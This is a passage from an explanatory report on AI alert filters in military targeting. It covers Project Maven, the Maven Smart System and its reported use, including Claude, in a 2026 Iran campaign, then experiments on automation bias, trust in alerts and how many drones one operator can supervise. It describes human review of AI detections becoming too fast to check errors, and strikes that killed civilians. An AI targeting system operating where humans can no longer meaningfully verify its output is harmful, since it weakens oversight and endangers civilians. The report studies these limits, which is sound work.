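The analysts found more targets with the filter but took longer to find them. Wilson and Patel think this is because analysts found only a few obvious targets without it, which would make their average time look short. The filter did not reduce workload as measured by electrodes on the scalp, although this was one of the system's main aims. About 98% of all mouse clicks were to play or wind through video, so the analysts were evidently still watching a lot of it.

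The sample was too small for statistical tests, with click data from eight analysts and brain data from six, so the rise from 57% to 80% could be chance. Sorting by picture quality rather than content also removes poor footage whether or not it shows a target, and an enemy who moves at night or in bad weather may appear mostly in poor footage.

### Project Maven

The US military's best-known alert filter came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to sort drone video with computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. The project was meant to solve problems like the one Manson describes, in which five people stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot.

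Maven's software reached the field that December. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, it identified people, vehicles and types of building in video from ScanEagle drones with about 80% accuracy after a week in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project, reports worse results in Somalia, where special operations troops at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later came to value it somewhat, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

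Both accounts may be right. They concern different places, and an accuracy of 80% can mean that the software correctly names four out of five objects in a test set, while the share of its detections that are false depends on how much empty ground it searches. Neither figure describes current software, but the two are still confused in later claims about Maven.

A correct detection can also lead to a terrible decision. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and that a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second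 review. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but a filter's positive predictive value for vehicles does not measure the probability that the people inside are a threat, which has a separate base rate.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven's detections originally appeared in whatever video software a unit already used. The Maven Smart System, developed by the company Palantir, put them on a shared digital map with other intelligence. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it. The system draws on many military and commercial sensors and automatically highlights images for intelligence analysts to review. It then passes a possible target to the people who choose targets, to the unit that will fire, and back to analysts who assess the damage. Users select which algorithms to run.

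That choice gives operators some control over the filter. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. When operators saw accuracy fall, they sometimes switched algorithms off altogether, which Probasco counts as justified scepticism. But operators can only react to errors they notice. When an algorithm starts to miss targets, fewer alerts appear, and operators can easily take this to mean that less is happening on the battlefield.

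The system's first major operational use was in the war in Ukraine. Manson says the software initially performed poorly with snow and tanks, and companies retrained it overnight on new satellite images. On a record day, the corps passed 267 "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, according to Kraus. But *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that the software still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, searching 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections, which would take more than eight hours to check at 30 seconds each.

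The latest public test results are from 2024. Kane and Chaudhry report that in the corps's own evaluations, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. They add that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has since closed, widened or reversed. AI has improved a great deal in two years, so 60% is probably a poor guide to the present system. The figure also doesn't show how many alerts were false, because it combines false alerts with missed objects.

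### What "20 people instead of 2,000" measures

Supporters of the Maven Smart System often cite a comparison from Probasco. The 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, showed that it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

The comparison suggests that far fewer people can now handle a similar flow of targets, and the saving in labour is probably large even if the exact ratio is wrong. It does not measure whether those people chose the right targets. Probasco deliberately leaves out operational details of a system still in use, so the comparison includes no error rate and no count of missed targets or civilian casualties.

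The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs either. The 20 are members of a cell, while the 2,000 are staff whose work benefited a cell. At least 21 companies helped develop the newer system, and their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises but are not counted among the 20. The alert filter also doesn't explain the whole reduction in staff. Before Maven, the units that coordinate artillery fire had no easy access to satellite images, and staff passed requests along by hand. Better data links and digital forms would have eliminated the need for many staff even if people still had to search every image.

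Later versions of the claim are stronger. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that "had required 2,000 personnel" in 2003. They present a comparison between two organisations as a statement about how many people the work needs.

Army leaders also hope that the system will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. A 20-person cell doing this would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, including the time to pass it along. That is more than the 30 seconds in the worked example, but very little for the full procedure in US targeting doctrine, which Kane and Chaudhry summarise as positive identification, an estimate of collateral damage weighed against military necessity, and a legal review.

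### Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign

The United States used the Maven Smart System on a much larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

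Besides filtering images, the system by then took in at least 179 streams of data and included large language models, among them Anthropic's Claude. Kane and Chaudhry write that the US military used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. Manson specifies that the language models sped up the steps that lead to a decision, but did not find targets in imagery. According to GZERO Media (2026), adding them raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. Manson told the outlet that the ability to cross-check was eroding as the process sped up.

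A capacity of 5,000 targets a day means one every 17 seconds around the clock, though each review can take longer because many people can work in parallel. The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, nevertheless told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. No public figures show how long reviews took or how many proposed targets the reviewers rejected. A low rejection rate could mean that the filter selected targets well or that reviewers lacked the time to find its mistakes.

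On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites media reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Kane and Chaudhry think the evidence so far points to wider failures, including old intelligence and unconnected databases, rather than one specific AI error. The Pentagon has not released its findings. If old data was the cause, a stricter threshold might not have helped, because a system can assign high confidence to a building whose recorded use is years out of date.

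By July the US commander in the region was reportedly telling Washington that the military had mostly exhausted its list of targets in Iran. When few targets remain, the base rate is likely to fall, and a fixed threshold is then likely to produce a growing share of false alerts. It is unknown whether this happened in Iran. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody, inside or outside the programme, can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that this kind of gap in knowledge worries him more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards.

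## When operators follow alerts, ignore them or trust silence

An operator who works with an alert filter has to decide how far to trust its alerts and how far to trust its silence. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer called the first kind of trust compliance, which means acting when the system alerts, and the second reliance, which means assuming that all is well when it is silent. An operator with four drones complies by turning to a video as soon as the filter marks a vehicle on it, and relies on the filter by planning a new route while nothing is marked.

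Meyer proposed the distinction after an experiment described in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Students had to detect visual signals using a warning indicator that was informative in some conditions and worthless in others. They adjusted only partly to the quality of the warnings and kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment.

A later paper by Meyer, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, analysed how a well-informed person would respond. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. In the earlier drone example, an operator should comply far less readily at the low threshold, where 9% of alerts are real, than at the high one, where 44% are. The operator should rely almost completely on silence at both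 thresholds, because at most about one in 5,000 of the objects not flagged is a target.

Experiments support half of the prediction that false alarms damage only compliance and misses damage only reliance. Misses mainly damage reliance, but false alarms seem to damage both. If the whole prediction held, a designer could set the threshold according to which kind of trust mattered more.

### Simulated drone flights

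Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested Meyer's idea at the University of Illinois in two experiments, reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). Participants flew a simulated drone between waypoints, searched for targets on the ground and monitored the aircraft's gauges. An audible alert warned them of system failures, sometimes wrongly. More misses worsened only the measures of reliance. More false alarms appeared to harm both compliance and reliance, but the measures were not sensitive enough to settle whether they did.

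A follow-up study with eye tracking was published first. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues divided 39 student pilots into four groups, and each pilot faced ten gauge failures. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the fourth group's aid gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers rated both imperfect aids as 60% reliable and told the pilots which kind of error to expect.

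| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Ground targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Busy pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid missed more than half of the failures, although the aid alerted them to nine out of ten. After an alert they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with about 4 seconds for pilots with either of the other aids. They then spent roughly 7 seconds checking whether the alert was real. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond late to real alerts, or ignore them, because they have come to expect false ones.

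Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked promptly when it sounded, so their compliance was intact. But they didn't trust its silence, and spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots with no aid. They also found fewer targets on the ground, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The cry-wolf effect is surprisingly large, given that about 75% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts were real, compared with 88% for the miss-prone aid. Three false alarms in a session seem too few for pilots to have learned to wait 16 seconds, so they may have been reacting largely to what the experimenters had told them about the aid. If so, an alert filter's reputation within a unit could affect compliance as much as its actual record.

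Hospitals have a similar problem called alert fatigue, which Ray (2026) defines as "alert dismissals due to excessive or irrelevant alerts". Military alerts can also be accurate but irrelevant. If a filter correctly marks every truck in a district, its operator may learn to ignore the alerts because few of the trucks are of any interest.

### Why false alarms also reduce trust in silence

Ten failures per pilot give little statistical power. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) therefore replaced the drone with two simpler tasks and included many more errors. The report led to a journal article the next year. Thirty-two students tracked a drifting target with a joystick while checking whether a gauge had left its permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds. The gauge was deliberately hard to read and required mental arithmetic.

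A failure occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. The false-alarm-prone aid signaled all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The miss-prone aid signaled only 8 failures and gave no false alarms. Each aid was right in 48 trials, or 60%. The students again knew which kind of error to expect.

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were the worst at detecting failures. Their sensitivity (d′) was 2.0, compared with 2.6 with the miss-prone aid and 3.0 with no aid. They took 1.7 seconds to respond to a real alert, compared with 0.4 seconds with the miss-prone aid. Distrust slowed them down, but they still accepted 35% of the false alarms.

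Students with the false-alarm-prone aid also tracked the moving target worse than students with a perfect aid, even in trials where the false-alarm-prone aid stayed silent. Its silence was always correct, so they had no reason to check the gauge until the aid sounded. Misses had no similar side effect, since students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as fast as students with the perfect one.

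Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. False alarms are conspicuous and annoying, whereas a miss may go unnoticed, so people may conclude from false alarms that the aid is generally bad. The frequent alerts may also have been distracting. Or students may have read the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alert quickly. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the students responded more slowly, not faster. But the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. Someone who expects alerts that often has good reason to look early, and may still double-check when one comes, which would slow the response. The experiment therefore shows that false alarms draw attention away from other work, but it is weaker evidence that they destroy trust in silence.

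A later experiment, with aids between 55% and 100% reliable, found smaller crossover effects in both directions, as misses also reduced compliance a little. Distrust can probably spread between aids as well. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people monitor two gauges, each with its own aid, during a simulated drone task. The two aids differed in reliability, but participants did not seem to judge each one separately. On a shared map that combines many detection algorithms, one poor algorithm could therefore make operators slower to act on detections from the good ones.

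Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. According to Wickens and colleagues, designers have usually assumed the opposite and set thresholds low so that aids rarely miss anything. But Dixon's conclusion depends on people being able to see the raw data. In these experiments the gauge stayed on the screen, and students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed. A drone operator whose filter has sent most of the video to an archive cannot catch misses this way, so they are likely to do far more harm there.

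### How reliable an aid must be

In the drone flights, busy pilots did worse with either imperfect aid than with no aid. In a 2007 review of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon tried to find how reliable an aid must be to avoid this. They included only experiments that compared an imperfect aid with no aid, gave participants access to the raw data, and warned them of the aid's errors or let them experience some. Performance rose with reliability, the share of the aid's judgements that were correct. Below about 70%, people did worse with the aid than without it.

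An aid can be worse than nothing, partly because people may find it hard to ignore. Meyer's students never fully learned to disregard worthless warnings. An alert also interrupts whatever the operator is doing, even if the operator then decides that it is false.

The US Federal Aviation Administration later re-examined the 70% figure to judge whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to put on air traffic controllers' radar displays. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, called the 2007 review informal and analysed 12 studies more rigorously. They put the crossover point at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%, so the evidence is consistent with a crossover at either 50% or 70%. They found no statistically reliable link between performance and the hit rate, the false-alarm rate or the positive predictive value.

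Other experiments are broadly consistent with a crossover in this region. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved people's detection, while an aid with 60% reliability did not. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* tested alarms that missed events, at four levels of reliability from about 69% to 94%. Every group, including the one with the least reliable alarms, monitored better than people without alarms. But that group's improvement took extra attention, and the group did relatively worse at a second task. An operator directing several drones always has a second task, so whether such an aid helps depends on how much that task matters.

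For military filters, the definition of reliability is a bigger problem than the exact percentage. Reliability counts every harmless item that the aid correctly stays silent about as a success, and the number of such items depends on how the analyst counts them. Rein and colleagues' aircraft software scored above 72%, the top of their interval, when they counted a large set of correct silences, and below 39%, the bottom, when they counted none.

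This problem is much worse in surveillance, since both thresholds in the drone example would score about 99% or better. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, half of the trials contained a failure. The 70% rule may fairly summarize laboratory tasks in which real events are common, but it hardly helps a commander judge a filter that searches for rare targets.

### Acting on a wrong alert, or failing to act without one

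Operators can trust automation too much as well as too little. Excessive trust, known as automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong alert, for example by approving a strike on a farm truck that the software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because no alert came, for example by letting a real launcher escape when the software didn't flag it.

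An operator can avoid the first error by examining the evidence for the alert, since the truck is on the screen. To avoid the second, the operator has to search where the system has given no reason to look. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) give an operator's failure to react as an example of apparent over-reliance on automation in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* "Over-reliance" is a fair description if the operator could have seen the launcher and didn't bother to look, but less fair if the filter had removed the video or the operator had so many alerts to judge that they couldn't search for anything else.

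Students with the miss-prone aid in Dixon and colleagues' experiment made few omission errors, but they knew that the aid would miss failures, and a coloured flash after each trial showed whether they had answered correctly. Operators of a military filter seldom get such feedback, so they may never learn to trust its silence less.

Better software does not necessarily reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a filter is wrong about 10% of its alerts and its wary operator catches four-fifths of the errors, so that 2% of alerts lead to mistakes. A better filter is wrong about only 2%, but its trusting operator catches just a fifth of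 the errors. Mistakes then follow 1.6% of alerts, a drop of only a fifth, even though the filter makes 80% fewer errors.

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject automated advice in favour of their own judgement even when they have evidence that the automation is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

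In laboratory studies, people also make too little use of good advice. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants received a judgement and an estimate of certainty from a fairly sensitive aid (d′ = 3). They combined this advice with their own judgement so poorly that their performance approached that of the least efficient model in the comparison. Pairs of people used each other's judgements much better. An operator can therefore show automation bias on one alert and aversion on the next, and a programme that reduces one error may not reduce the other.

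### The West Point experiment

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from civilians, although nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce this bias. Kahn and colleagues therefore tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

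The cadets came from a compulsory international relations course in which 529 students were invited to take part. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which had used the same task.

Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features obscured. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants read that its source either had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them.

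Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias on the five easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's advice for themselves. Civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of 1,592 trials, and cadets in 3.9% of 516. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets, based on a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, trust in AI, AI background and practice scores. On both measures, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to be misled.

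Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Some of their results suggest other causes. AI background, a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience, did not predict automation bias in the model. Cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%), so they may have been less willing to take anyone's advice.

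The cadets had good reason to be confident. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, whereas civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing lose little by following advice, so some of the civilians' apparent automation bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill.

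Cadets paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the source was. They switched in 8.5% of trials when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was described as unfinished, while the civilians' rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, which it would be in a military system whose test record predicted its accuracy. In the experiment, however, the advice was equally likely to be wrong whatever the description, so the cadets were relying on a label that didn't predict accuracy.

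The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that civilians rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of trials and cadets in 44.4%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But they counted a rejection whenever someone kept their first answer after correct advice, which would include people whose first answer was already right. If about half of the advice was correct, as random assignment implies, participants were counted as rejecting roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. It is much more likely that most of them already agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

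The experiment has other limits as a guide to operations. The cadets were students taking a survey of about 12 minutes for a small course bonus, and their mistakes hurt nobody. Chatbots became widely used in the three years between the two samples. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. This is true of the first answer, but less obviously of the decision to trust an AI's correction. The civilians also came from nine countries, so nationality may account for part of the gap.

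The experiment tested only errors of commission, which is its most important limitation for understanding alert filters. Every participant saw every aircraft and had to classify it. In trials without advice, they gave one answer and moved on, so nobody could fail to act because an alert was missing. A filter makes that error possible. The West Point results are encouraging about how future officers might judge a doubtful alert, but they provide no evidence about whether those officers would notice a missing one.

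### Whether explanations help

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether people are less likely to accept wrong advice when software shows them the reasoning behind it. They ran two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory, in which participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software agent, RoboLeader, recommended changes of route. Some recommendations were wrong, and the researchers treated accepting one of these as the main sign of complacency. RoboLeader showed different participants different amounts of its reasoning.

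In the first experiment, participants had information only about the convoy's current route. Access to the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. But when the agent added ambiguous information, complacency returned, performance fell and trust matched the agent's reliability less well. In the second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested alternative route. The agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals seemed to matter more.

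The explanation may have helped in the first experiment because it supplied facts that participants lacked, and they may have needed it less once they could compare the routes themselves. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti similarly found that the best designs encourage people to check the software's output independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A clear, time-stamped picture of the truck may therefore help a drone operator more than a paragraph on why the software classified it as a launcher.

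Explanations also accompany recommendations, so they don't help operators when the system misses something. To reduce omission errors, a designer would have to give operators a way to check what the filter leaves out, such as a regular sample of rejected video. None of these experiments tested such a check.

### Adding warnings for several robots

Warnings become more attractive as the number of machines grows, because nobody can watch every machine at once. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people, mostly university students, to supervise three or six simulated robots on a map, with and without warnings. They excluded one participant who preferred just to watch, and analysed the results of the other 21. Each session lasted two and a half minutes.

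Every five seconds, one robot began to stray from its route. If the participant did nothing for six seconds, the robot either corrected itself or stopped completely. In the sessions with warnings, an orange icon appeared beside the robot's name as soon as it strayed. In the other sessions, participants had to notice the deviation on the map.

With six robots, the median number of complete stops was two without warnings and zero with them. Participants also took about 2.1 seconds longer to redirect a straying robot without warnings. With three robots, the added delay was only about 1 second, and the number of stops did not differ significantly. Participants reported a lower mental load with warnings.

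With six robots and no warnings, a median of 18% of the straying robots corrected themselves before the participant acted, compared with none in the other conditions. Bahodi and colleagues suggest that people become more willing to let robots act autonomously when the task is harder. Participants may also have failed to notice the problem within six seconds, and the record doesn't show whether they chose to leave a robot alone or overlooked it.

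Participants rated the robots as more capable when there were six than when there were three, although the software was the same. Problems occurred at the same overall rate, so each robot in the larger group went wrong half as often. People may have been judging the robots by how often each one visibly failed. If operators of real drones do the same, they could trust each drone more as the fleet grows, even though they have less time to check it.

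The warnings in this experiment appeared whenever a robot strayed and never when it didn't, so participants had no reason to start ignoring them and missed nothing by assuming all was well without one. Bahodi and colleagues found that people tended to fixate on the warnings when they had them, which is efficient as long as every problem produces one. They did not test what would happen if a robot left its route while its icon still showed no problem.

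## How many platforms one operator can handle

Warnings helped Bahodi's participants more with six robots than with three, because every added robot leaves the operator less time for the others. The number of platforms one operator can handle, called fan-out, depends mainly on how long each platform can run unattended and how much attention it then needs. The usual formula for fan-out can be worked out by hand, but it leaves out most of what goes wrong in practice.

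### Neglect time and interaction time

The formula comes from two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They start from the idea that a robot becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it. Neglect time is how long the robot stays above some minimum acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the user needs to deal with it, which includes working out what is wrong, deciding what to do and entering the command. Then

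fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone searches a road acceptably for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. While it runs unattended, the operator can deal with ten other drones for 30 seconds each, so the fan-out is 300/30 + 1 = 11.

Neither quantity is a fixed property of the machine. One of Olsen and Goodrich's examples is a robot that travels in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time is shorter when the obstacles are closer together, or when the user distrusts it and so checks on it sooner. A designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, but this raises the calculated fan-out without getting more work done. A robot that accepts more elaborate instructions may run for longer but take so long to instruct that the operator gains nothing.

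### Time spent waiting

The formula assumes that platforms need help one at a time and get it immediately. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, add the assumptions that the operator is never idle while a platform needs help and always attends to the right one. None of these assumptions holds for long with real operators.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time that platforms spend waiting. A drone may wait during an interaction, while the operator works out a new route for it. It may wait in a queue, while the operator deals with another drone. Or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. They count the first kind as part of interaction time, and add the other two to it:

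fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example also waits 60 seconds, the estimate falls from 11 to 300/90 + 1, or about 4.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, most of them serving officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences, in one 30-minute session with 7 events that required a change of plan and another with 13. The participants had one of four scheduling aids:

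- a table of text
- a coloured timeline
- a timeline that also pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested changes
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds

Most of the waiting happened because the operator had not noticed that a platform needed attention. This accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of platforms one operator can handle, by 36% to 67%, depending on the aid. The smallest drop was with the software that fired by itself.

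Participants did worst with the aid that suggested changes, although it was meant to reduce workload. They kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that this group was not effectively controlling even its four drones.

Only three people used each aid, so the ranking of the aids is uncertain. The measure of unnoticed needs is also indirect. The researchers counted a need as unnoticed whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was not engaged in any task, which they judged from mouse clicks and time stamps. This count would include times when the operator had seen the problem and was thinking about it before clicking.

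A more basic weakness of the revised formula is that it counts a drone's wait in the queue as work for the operator. It adds the wait to interaction time, even though the operator is busy with another drone during that wait. Cummings and Mitchell call the result an upper limit rather than a prediction, but in some conditions it may be lower than the number of drones people can manage.

### The operator as a server with a queue

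Queues also grow with the number of platforms, so no single allowance for waiting suits every fleet. Nehme and Cummings describe a model that treats the operator as a server, like a bank with one clerk. Platforms arrive when they need attention, and the operator serves one at a time. Utilisation is the share of time the operator is busy with these requests. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the standard result from queueing theory is

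average wait = service time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

Suppose each platform needs an average of 30 seconds every five minutes, which is 10% of the operator's time. Seven platforms give 70% utilisation and an average wait of 30 × 0.7/0.3 = 70 seconds. Nine platforms give 90% utilisation and an average wait of 270 seconds, nearly four times as long.

This simple formula overstates the wait for a small fleet. It assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue is. But a drone already waiting cannot join the queue again, so requests arrive more slowly as the queue grows. The table compares the simple formula with a model that allows for this, in which each drone runs for an average of 300 seconds before it needs the operator again.

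| Platforms | Utilisation, simple formula | Average wait, simple formula | Utilisation, small-fleet model | Average wait, small-fleet model | Share of time each platform needs help, small-fleet model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 20 s | 35% | 10 s | 12% |
| 7 | 70% | 70 s | 59% | 25 s | 16% |
| 9 | 90% | 270 s | 73% | 41 s | 19% |
| 11 | Over 100% | Grows without limit | 84% | 64 s | 24% |

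The original formula's answer of 11 drones works only if they need help in perfect rotation. If they need it at random, each of the 11 spends about a quarter of its time waiting for the operator or being helped. That may be acceptable for drones mapping a coast, but it would be useless for Patriot's 15-second veto, for which even the 25-second average wait with seven platforms is too long.

The same numbers show that Cummings and Mitchell's formula is circular, because its estimate depends on the number of drones in the test. If an experimenter measures the waits with four drones, about 10 seconds each, the formula gives a fan-out of 8 or 9. With 11 drones, it gives about 4. The estimate matches the number tested only at six or seven drones, and an experimenter wouldn't know in advance to test that number.

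### The Tomahawk experiment and the 70% limit

The best-known evidence on large numbers of platforms comes from the Tomahawk simulation described earlier, which Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in 2007. Performance fell only at 16 missiles. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) explain that operators could manage as many as 12 because they made only mission-level decisions, while software did all the flying and navigation. A Tomahawk also travels fast and doesn't come back, so there is little time or fuel for an operator to do much with it. A drone that circles a town for 20 hours may need far more decisions.

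Cummings and Mitchell cite the Tomahawk experiment and two other studies as evidence that operators generally perform significantly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time. In the worked example, an operator reaches that level with seven drones under the simple formula and with between eight and nine under the small-fleet model.

The 70% limit may come partly from queueing rather than from human limitations. Waits grow steeply as utilisation rises, and platforms would also wait if a tireless machine replaced the operator. An operator at 90% utilisation probably also has less time to look around and plan, but measuring utilisation alone cannot separate the two effects.

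Utilisation is also a crude measure, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge, because it treats all kinds of interaction alike. Thirty seconds spent approving a routine turn count the same as thirty seconds spent deciding whether to fire. Low utilisation doesn't guarantee good supervision, since the operators in Hart's quiet missions had very little to do and were often distracted.

### Why published numbers run from 1 to 12

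Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively in several earlier simulations. They classified the simulations by the levels of automation described earlier, which they estimated from what each study reported.

| Study | What the software did | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, no extra help | Kept the drone stable | 1 |
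| Dixon and colleagues, autopilot | Also helped with navigation | 2 |
| Dixon and colleagues, automatic alerts | Kept the drone stable and helped with the mission | 2 |
| Ruff and colleagues | Navigated with approval or a veto, and proposed mission decisions for approval | 4 |
| Dunlap | Proposed routes and targets for approval | 4 |
| Cummings and colleagues | Proposed routes for approval and helped with mission decisions | 5 |
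| Lewis and colleagues | Navigated alone and made mission decisions subject to approval or veto | 8 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Navigated alone and proposed mission decisions for approval | 12 |

In a study of air traffic controllers, who manage aircraft but not their missions, one controller could handle 11 aircraft. Across studies, operators can handle more platforms as automation increases, especially once they no longer have to navigate. But the studies also used different vehicles, missions and interfaces, so automation may not explain all of the increase.

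Most of these studies had no common measure of performance, and expert observers usually judged whether the operator did acceptably. Such judgments can hide problems like those in Dunlap's study, where operators got used to accepting the software's proposals, which were usually right, and attacked more non-targets when automation was higher. They could manage four drones partly because they had stopped checking some of the decisions.

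Counting the cost of errors can lower the estimate. In the study that gave a maximum of five, the researchers also modelled the cost of fuel, missed targets and delays. The best number was between two and four drones, because a smaller fleet missed too many targets and a larger one cost more and waited longer.

Even for a single task, the formulas predict fan-out poorly. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, asked 12 people to direct two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze for eight minutes. The robots collected objects, but before a robot could pick one up, the operator had to find a city on a map. Any robot still in the maze at the end was lost. The score was the number of objects collected minus robots lost.

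The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they went deeper into the maze to get them. They also lost more robots than the smaller teams. The best team size was between four and six.

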